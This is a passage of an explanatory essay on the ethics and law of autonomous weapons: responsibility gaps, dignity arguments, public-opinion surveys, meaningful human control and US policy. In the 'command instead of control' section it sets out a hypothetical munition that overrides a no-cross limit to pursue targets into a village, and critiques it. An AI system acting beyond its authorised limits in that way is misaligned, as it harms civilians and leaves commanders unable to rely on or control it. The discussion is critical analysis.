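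Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are not fully under their officers' control but are too immature to be held responsible for what they do. He expects the same to be true of advanced military robots for the foreseeable future. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a while, but armies would come under pressure to drop the requirement as combat got faster.

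Sparrow's argument does not, by his own account, cover loitering munitions. He says that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the officer who uses them remains responsible. He was worried about machines with something like beliefs and desires of their own.

For those machines, the weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one about the commander. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. Schieman writes that people who release lethal robots will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for what the robots do. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also reject Sparrow's argument.

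Sparrow still has a reply. Suppose tests show the machine to be more careful than most soldiers, so launching it is not reckless. If it then commits a massacre, the commander took a reasonable risk and the programmers did good work, yet many people are dead and no person decided to kill them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he thinks it matters if a weapon *typically* leaves nobody to blame. A massacre that a machine chose to commit also doesn't look much like an accident such as a shell blown off course. This part of his argument still holds despite the comparison with the dog, though it applies to machines that nobody has built. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the criticisms he has reviewed to that point do not rule out ethical uses in constrained roles, and turns to a different moral objection.

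### Commanders, states and manufacturers

The December draft of the Geneva text stated that people can't transfer responsibility to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. That line rules out blaming the munition for the minibus, but it doesn't settle which people should answer for it, or how.

The commander answers first for her own decision to launch. "Command responsibility" is a separate legal doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a military commander can be guilty if she should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This would cover a general who ignored reports that his officers were firing these munitions into busy streets. It doesn't make him responsible for the munition in the same way, because a munition isn't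 a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

The state is easier to hold responsible in principle. Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant to do wrong. But the family of someone killed in the minibus usually can't bring the claim themselves, and governments seldom press such claims against each other successfully. If the commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, there may have been no violation. In that case the state may offer money but doesn't have to.

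The manufacturer may have been negligent, for example if it never tested the classifier on minibuses. Sparrow's point that the programmers couldn't predict the machine's choice is a poor defence to this. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that in negligence law, only the *kind* of harm has to be foreseeable, not precisely how it comes about. An AI agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk that its owner should have foreseen. They write mainly about companies, but their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons.

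Courts have little experience with such claims. Blycha and colleagues cite a suit California filed on 16 November 2026, accusing OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Claims over weapons face further obstacles. In the United States, for example, a contractor that built equipment to precise government specifications has a strong defence.

### The gap that remains

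Responsibility for war crimes is the hardest to assign, because these crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The ICC's statute makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct an attack against civilians, and its judges have generally held that recklessness is not enough. Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness.

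The commander's liability for the attack on the minibus therefore depends on what she knew. If she sent the munition to kill civilians, she committed a war crime. If she knew from test results that it often attacks minibuses and launched it over a busy road anyway, she was reckless, and whether that is a war crime depends on which court tries her. If the results were in a file that she should have read but didn't, her army might discipline her, but an international prosecution would be unlikely to succeed. If the developers had changed the software the night before without telling anyone, she may have done nothing wrong.

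This gap also exists for weapons operated by humans. In 2015 an American aircraft with a human crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, reasoning that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Autonomy would probably make such gaps more common, because the errors may be spread across training data, an update, a review and a launch order, with a different person responsible for each and none guilty of more than carelessness.

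Better records would narrow the gap somewhat. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what measures are in place to document how a weapon identifies and prioritises its targets, so that the state can investigate alleged violations. In the minibus case, investigators would also need the software version, its test results and proof of who had seen them. A loitering munition destroys its computer when it hits, so much of that record would have to be stored elsewhere before launch.

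## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Suppose engineers fix the loitering munition from the road example so that it recognises surrendering soldiers, makes fewer errors than any human crew and no longer mistakes minibuses for missile launchers. Most objections to autonomous weapons would then lose their force. Philosophers call these objections contingent, because they depend on faults that engineers might repair. Some people would still object, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it chooses.

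The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that would hold even if the software improved. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that they were dissatisfied with most existing objections, which were contingent and would often apply equally to driverless cars. Errors and biased training data are contingent in this sense. The responsibility gap is harder to classify, since better records would narrow it but might not close it.

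### The dignity argument

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued for a ban on the basis of human rights and humanitarian principles. His central claim was that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Kahn, 2022). Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called using unmanned systems for force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Human Rights Watch adds that machines can't understand the value of a life because they are not alive, and that their algorithms reduce people to data points.

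These versions differ, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if the decision that they should die comes from someone able to grasp what killing is.
2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, the machine makes that decision.
4. So the weapon violates the dignity of the people it selects, even if they are all lawful targets.

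Heyns's remark was about policing, where officers may normally kill only to protect life and so must consider what a particular person is doing. A soldier may lawfully kill enemy soldiers while they sleep. The claim that each target in war has a right to individual consideration therefore needs a further argument.

Critics mostly attack the first premise. A gunner who shells a trench never sees the people in it, a mine kills whoever steps on it, and a panicked soldier who shoots at a noise hasn't weighed anybody's life. If these killings violate dignity too, autonomous weapons are not special, and if they don't, it is unclear why a robot's killing does. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining the difference.

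Defenders can accept the comparison with mines, which many people want to ban anyway. They can also say that the gunner did decide to kill the people in that trench, and that the panicked soldier was capable of weighing a life and can be blamed for failing to. Skerker and his colleagues suggest an answer based on what soldiers owe each other. On their view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, and a commander can't pass her permission to kill on to a machine. This would explain why a robot is worse than a shell. But it is hard to tell whether soldiers have accepted such specific terms, and a soldier about to die may not care about them.

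Others dispute the third premise. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically little different from deploying a soldier, since in both cases a commander relies on an agent she doesn't directly control. If so, the commander has made the decision to kill, and the robot carries out the details.

Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that if the robot itself does the killing, using it fails to respect the enemy's humanity. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, much as with the treatment of dead bodies. He still thinks disrespect of this conventional kind is enough to justify a prohibition.

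A munition with a fixed classifier and a target profile seems much more like a tool for killing than a killer, because people chose the pattern it looks for and it has no view about who should die. The dignity argument is therefore weaker against weapons that armies could field today than against future machines that think for themselves, although campaigners use it against both.

### Does a killer have to act for the right reasons?

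Purves and his colleagues first argue that a programmed machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as a complete set of rules, which they say nobody can do. They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong.

Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first of these premises, because machine learning lets a system infer principles from examples instead of following a list of rules. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because chatbots now discuss moral problems fluently even though nobody wrote out the rules of morality for them. Their fluency doesn't prove that they exercise moral judgement, however.

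Even a machine without moral judgement might choose better targets. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It seems perverse to prefer the soldier, so Purves and his colleagues need their other argument:

1. A combatant should kill only for the right reasons, such as that the target is a threat to others.
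2. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as a reason.
3. A machine has none of these.
4. So a machine never kills for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules, but not for any moral reason. Most people would be uneasy about an army with a policy of recruiting such men.

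But some of that unease may come from our expectation that the racist will do something terrible as soon as nobody is watching, which doesn't apply to a machine without hatred. A critic can also say that we judge a soldier's character by his motives, but whether he was right to shoot depends on whom he hits and why that person is a lawful target. Or the critic can accept the premise that killing must be done for the right reasons and apply it to the commander, who does have reasons. Purves and his colleagues would answer that her reasons for launching the weapon are not reasons for killing the particular person it picks.

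Their argument oddly implies that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They accept this but also say that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement. They think there is always a reason against letting a machine make such choices, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. Their argument therefore doesn't support an absolute ban. Strawser has also argued that commanders should not expose their own soldiers to lethal risk without good cause, which can be a reason to send a machine.

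### The chance of mercy

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote about an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, because a man holding up his trousers looked too much like a fellow creature, whereas an autonomous weapon that matched the man to its target profile would have fired.

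The argument from mercy is that there is always some chance that a human enemy will spare the person targeted, that a machine removes this chance, and that removing it wrongs that person. Critics dispute the last step because mercy is, by definition, not owed to anyone. They also point out that the freedom that lets one soldier hold his fire lets another shoot a prisoner. And a developer could program a weapon to spare lawful targets in some situations. Defenders reply that a rule written months earlier is not a response to the man with the trousers. That seems right, but it shows only that something valuable would be lost, not that the target has been wronged.

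Soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters more in practice. Many Syrian soldiers deserted because they were unwilling to kill civilians for Bashar al-Assad, whereas robots would have kept firing. Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but a dictator would be unlikely to buy them. This objection depends on who controls the weapons, so it doesn't show that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, but better technology alone wouldn't answer it.

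### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known argument on the other side is that people behave so badly in war that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes this argument in his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in Communications of the ACM. He calls the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

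A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It doesn't get angry or frightened. It could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and report crimes committed by the soldiers beside it. Arkin also mentions "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency to fit new information into a story they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

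Arkin concludes that if a robot would kill fewer civilians, a ban could lead to innocent deaths. But he wants robots used only in specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and alongside soldiers in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the benefits are real, and would accept a ban if researchers can't achieve them.

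He has better evidence about people than about machines. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* says that he relies mainly on a 2006 US Army study of troops in Iraq, and calls the number of war crimes that the troops admitted to, or saw but didn't report, "staggering". That sets a low standard for robots to meet but doesn't show that any robot meets it, and armies haven't published the error rates needed to show that.

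*Crimes of Dispassion* challenges the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. It argues that people also lose their restraint when killing becomes authorised and routine, and that autonomous weapons would strengthen the effects of authorisation and routine on the people who use them. An army whose robots never panic could still carry out a well-organised massacre. Arkin's argument works best if commanders want to spare civilians and the only problem is that their soldiers fail to do so.

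Someone who accepts the dignity argument could agree with all of Arkin's facts and still object to autonomous weapons. But they would have to justify to a family why more of its members should die so that people do the killing. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) says that any argument for a ban must outweigh the strong moral reasons for these weapons. Dignity alone might outweigh them if Arkin's prediction came true by a small or uncertain margin, but it is hard to see how it could if the margin were wide.

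### Why people are different from objects

Many people accept a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself but reject a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. The dignity argument easily explains this difference, because a missile has no life to weigh. Neither do uncrewed drones and ground robots, which are a growing share of what armies attack.

Tanks are a harder case because they have crews. If every death requires someone to weigh that particular life, a weapon that finds a tank by itself and kills the three people inside is as bad as one that finds three soldiers on foot. Those who distinguish between targeting objects and targeting people can reply that the weapon classifies the tank, which is military by nature, and the crew die because they are in it. In the attack on foot soldiers, the human body is the pattern that sets off the weapon. This difference matters if the objection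 is to treating people as data, but it matters much less if the objection is to killing people without anyone having considered their lives.

There are also practical reasons for the distinction that don't depend on dignity. A soldier is easier than a tank to mistake for a civilian, and a weapon would also have to recognise when a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. Software may also recognise some groups of people less reliably than others, which Human Rights Watch fears would make these weapons discriminatory. These reasons depend on the technology's weaknesses and would last as long as they do. People can therefore support the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people without agreeing on the philosophy.

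### The Martens clause

The Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, lets moral feeling count in law even where no treaty bans a weapon. It keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaties don't cover. Additional Protocol I repeats it in modern wording.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On a narrow reading, it means only that a weapon is not automatically lawful just because no treaty bans it. On a broader reading, a weapon could be unlawful because most people find it abhorrent. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have relied on the clause, which makes public opinion part of the legal argument.

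The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed fully autonomous weapons (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?*, 2013). Active-duty troops were the most opposed, which counts against dismissing the objection as civilian squeamishness.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that this opposition weakened when respondents read that the weapons would be more useful militarily than the alternatives. He later said that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, disputed his approach, arguing that people may hold a principle and still drop it when they feel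 threatened, as happens with torture.

### Nine countries, six military uses

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the study between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses beforehand.

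Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and the researchers intended the AI to be more independent in each successive use within a group. The last column below is a simple average of the nine national means.

| Use | Lethal? | Britain | United States | China | Nine-country average |
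|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Find supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
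| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

In every country, respondents rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal use lowest of all. Taking people out of the decision made little difference to the non-lethal ratings but a clear difference to the lethal ones. Even so, the average for the autonomous weapon fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

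The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with national averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. The wording may explain much of this apparent contradiction. The survey described the autonomous weapon as a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which could have made people think of missiles or tanks. A question about a drone hunting individual soldiers might well have got much less favourable answers.

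Support for the six uses together depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the overall score, though in an unplanned analysis it did lower support for the autonomous weapon. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rival states to use it.

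The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show what causes these views. It left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Turkey, as well as people who don't use the internet. Comparisons between countries are only approximate. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People more strongly opposed in principle were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages may slightly overstate public acceptance.

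Horowitz changed what respondents knew about the enemy and the military benefit, while Jungherr and colleagues changed what the AI did. Neither found settled opposition to every autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's views depends on how far those views rest on moral conviction, and on whether people object to the weapon itself or to its likely results. A government that invokes the Martens clause can fairly claim that the public is uneasy about machines killing without human control. To claim that public conscience forbids such killing, it would need evidence that people still object after hearing the military arguments, preferably from countries that expect to be attacked.

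## What would meaningful human control require?

People who agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control may mean different things by "control". One person might want a soldier to approve every shot, while another might be satisfied if a general decides where to send the weapon. Diplomats also mean different things by "meaningful human control", which became a popular demand before anyone had agreed on a definition.

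### A phrase that suited everyone

Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into general use in 2013. In a paper on British policy, it called for individual attacks to remain under such control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it let diplomats stop arguing about what an autonomous weapon is and ask what a person has to do. It is also hard to oppose, and people who disagreed about the weapons themselves could all support it. A campaigner could take it to rule out any weapon that picks its own targets, while an officer could say that armies already had such control because they decide when and where to launch. This made the phrase useful for building a coalition but too vague to work well as a rule, since two governments could accept it and then field very different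 weapons.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that "meaningful human control" still has no universal definition. The Geneva group switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the amount of control to vary with the circumstances but doesn't specify how much any of them require. Human Rights Watch thinks this is backwards and wants the level of control to determine where an army may use a weapon.

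### What the main accounts would allow

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave one of the first detailed accounts in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They asked for three things:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and its users have had the training, so that people can control its use effectively.

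Horowitz and Scharre took existing weapons as their baseline. A gunner who shells a distant trench can't see who is in it or call back the shell. A definition of meaningful human control that required more control than the gunner has would condemn much of ordinary warfare without explaining what autonomy changes.

None of the three elements requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. Using the loitering munition from the road example, which hunts missile launchers after jamming has cut its radio link, could therefore satisfy them if the commander knew about the traffic and the test results. It would not satisfy them if the developers had changed the software the night before without telling her.

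Many other definitions do require a way to intervene. Drawing on reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund, Hepworth and colleagues list four common elements: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life. To intervene, operators must have enough time to understand what is happening. The munition fails this requirement as soon as it loses its link. A ship's automatic gun might fail too, because a sailor has only seconds to recognise a mistake before the gun fires at an incoming missile. Taken strictly, the requirement would rule out a weapon that navies have used for decades and few people object to.

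Drawing on theories of free will, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that people can control a system without operating it directly if it meets two conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

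Suppose a school bus stops beside a missile launcher. The commander would see the bus as a reason to wait. A munition that breaks off its dive when the bus appears meets the tracking condition in this case, even without a radio link. A munition that only matches the outline of a launcher does not, because it would attack whether or not the bus was there. This second munition might still be acceptable on a closed road, where the commander has already made sure there are no buses.

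This account can be stricter than requiring a person to approve each attack. An officer who approves targets every few seconds may fail the tracing condition if he doesn't understand how the software chose them. It can also be looser, since it would permit an unsupervised weapon that responded to the right facts. The tracing condition also addresses Sparrow's responsibility gap before a weapon is used, because it rules out using the weapon if the army can't name a responsible person.

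The account is difficult to turn into a test because nobody can list every fact that should make a weapon hold its fire. If a weapon responds correctly to the facts that testers thought of, that is weak evidence that it will respond correctly to others. The account would probably permit few autonomous weapons today outside simple environments, though it could permit more as the weapons improve.

### Command instead of control

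Hepworth and colleagues want to replace human control with human command. Their model is mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why and within what limits, and leaves the method to them. The Prussian army established the idea, and NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command. A machine would receive the same kind of order and use "disciplined initiative" to carry it out.

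They argue that constant human control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that makes AI useful in combat. They also find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then keep them from acting autonomously.

Their fictional example is a robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle has to notify her with a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves it afterwards, and the paper presents this as mission command working properly.

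That seems reasonable for an ambulance but alarming for a weapon. Suppose the munition is ordered to stay west of a bridge. The launchers drive across it while the radio link is down, and the munition follows them into a village because its mission was to destroy them. If a weapon can override its limits whenever the mission seems to require it, the commander can't rely on those limits when she judges the attack beforehand. If the limits are absolute, human command looks much like Horowitz and Scharre's version of control.

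The comparison with a subordinate also has a legal weakness, because a machine, unlike a soldier, can't answer in court for exceeding its orders. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always precedes a weapon's deployment, and they want accountability to rest on the controls and norms of the whole unit. This may leave no particular person answerable for a death. They concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines.

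### Where people can exercise control

Long before the munition flies, people can shape what it will hit. Its designers decide whether it can receive a stop signal, what it does when it loses the link and how much it records. If they leave out a stop function, no commander can use one later. US policy emphasizes design for this reason, as do Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. But designers know almost nothing about the particular road and evening on which the munition will be used.

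Legal reviewers come next, and can restrict the munition to certain targets or surroundings. Governments that see no need for new rules tend to rely on these reviews, since each state conducts its own. The reviews may be getting quicker. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo saying lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a simple gun, but it is enough for software that classifies targets only if good test results already exist, because nobody can produce them in that time.

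Whoever sets the target profile decides what the munition will treat as a launcher. Mission planners then choose where it searches and for how long. Human command puts the decisive point in these orders to the machine. The ICRC also wants limits on targets, area and time, but treats activation as the last moment when a person can judge the attack.

Human Rights Watch wants that judgement to come later. In a 2025 statement to the Geneva group, it accepted that "absolute human control is not required" but said people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because whoever uses the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage while both are changing. The ICRC accepts a commander's judgement of road traffic made just before an hour-long flight, but Human Rights Watch presumably would not. The two positions differ less when the flight is shorter.

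During the flight, a supervisor may be able to watch the munition and abort its attack. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees a move towards this supervisory role, from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Human Rights Watch objects that a kill switch is meaningful only to the extent that the operator has time to use it. The supervisor also has to notice that something is wrong, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

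An investigation comes too late for anyone the munition has already killed, but it can stop the same error from happening again if somebody keeps collecting data on the system after deployment. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small and covered surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

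### The control measures in the Geneva draft

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS combines several of these points. It calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then lists measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
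- Make its effects predictable and controllable, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself.
- Ensure that it can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- Ensure that people can deactivate it in time, "and/or" give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
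- Keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects", to reduce the risk to civilians.

The draft sets no figures, so a state could choose 20 minutes or 20 hours as its limit on duration. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can call back would still comply if it destroyed itself in time. The third measure would arguably rule out a weapon that interpreted its orders broadly, as the robot ambulance did, although a government could dispute what counts as a significant change. Read literally, "military objects" would also rule out soldiers on foot as targets, but the draft doesn't explicitly ban targeting people, and many governments would surely reject that reading.

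Other paragraphs apply before and after an attack. They call on states to test weapons realistically, train the people who use them, provide interfaces that operators can understand, and counter automation bias. The draft also requires states to have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have violated the laws of war.

### Why limits on area and time reduce errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre of a search area every hour, and that a weapon's classifier mistakes 0.5% of them for targets. Over 20 square kilometres and 2 hours, it processes 5 × 20 × 2 = 200 civilian vehicles and makes one error on average. Halving both the area and the time reduces this to 50 vehicles and an average of 0.25 errors.

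In general, the expected number of errors is

*v* × *A* × *t* × *e*,

where *v* is the number of civilian vehicles entering each square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *t* the time and *e* the error rate. An average of one error doesn't mean that every mission makes exactly one. If the errors are independent and the weapon sees *n* vehicles, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Invented mission | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
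|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 km² for 2 hours | 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 km² for 1 hour | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 20 km² for 2 hours, error rate 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |

The last row shows that, in this example, a narrower target profile has a slightly larger effect than halving both the area and the time. But improving a classifier that much may take months, while a commander can reduce the area and time in a minute.

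Every error becomes an attack only if the commander has sent enough munitions to strike everything they flag. In that case, the largest mission would have about a 26% chance of two or more wrong attacks. Allowing only one attack before a person must give fresh permission would reduce that chance to zero, though it wouldn't prevent the first mistake. This limit is especially useful because real errors are often not independent. If the classifier mistakes a certain type of timber lorry for a launcher, a convoy of those lorries could cause several errors in a row.

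These limits also reduce the number of real targets found. If launchers were spread over the area as evenly as the traffic, a smaller search would reduce correct and mistaken attacks in the same proportion, so the share of attacks that hit civilians would stay the same. That share falls only if the commander knows something about where the launchers are or when the road is quiet. A short mission helps her use that knowledge before it goes out of date.

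The limits also work only if armies keep to them. Human Rights Watch compares the case for them to the old argument that cluster munitions were safe to use against tanks in a desert. States that had these munitions repeatedly used them in cities and towns. An army can expand a drone's search area even more easily, because that area is only a setting.

### Should each state choose its own form of control?

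Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting. But Russia wants each state to choose what form that control takes.

There is a reasonable argument for letting each state choose its own arrangements for human control. The laws of war often require a result and leave armies to decide how to achieve it. A ship's crew defending itself against missiles needs different arrangements from an infantry unit with attack drones. Armies also don't want to publish how their operators can stop a weapon, in case an enemy copies the signal. But if each state also decides whether its own arrangements are adequate, the requirement doesn't forbid anything. In the same meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international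 law.

Turkey made a narrower reservation just before the Geneva group adopted its final report. According to another United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards and should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Few people ask for that much control, and Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, has said that absolute control isn't necessary.

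Turkey's reading of one paragraph in the final report shows the disagreement more clearly. Turkey said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could include a drone firing at whatever appears to threaten it. In that case, the authorisation might have come hours earlier from someone who didn't know what the drone would meet.

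### What the American standard requires

The United States avoids the word "control" in its main requirement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators of autonomous weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." A commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a munition but have no control over it a minute later.

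The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but some of its other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The military must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, which the directive says does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking.

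Three officials have to approve the weapon at each senior review, first before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, they check the design, the risks to anyone who isn't a target and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they check the test results, the operators' training, the final legal review and the plans for monitoring. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new round of approvals.

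Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences such as a ship's automatic gun don't need this senior review. The directive also exempts from it supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, if they target only objects, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jamming. Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any autonomous weapon. The weapon would still have to allow human judgement, but these officials wouldn't check whether it did.

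The review was little used in its first decade. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz, who by then worked on this policy at the Pentagon, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or developers had kept their designs within the exemptions.

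American officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who made a similar claim in 2026, that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

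But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further intervention, and explains how to get them approved. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon, but in that sense a soldier who arms a landmine is also in the loop. Horowitz was more accurate when he introduced the 2023 version, telling reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch said the revision showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the risks.

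### The rewrite ordered in 2026

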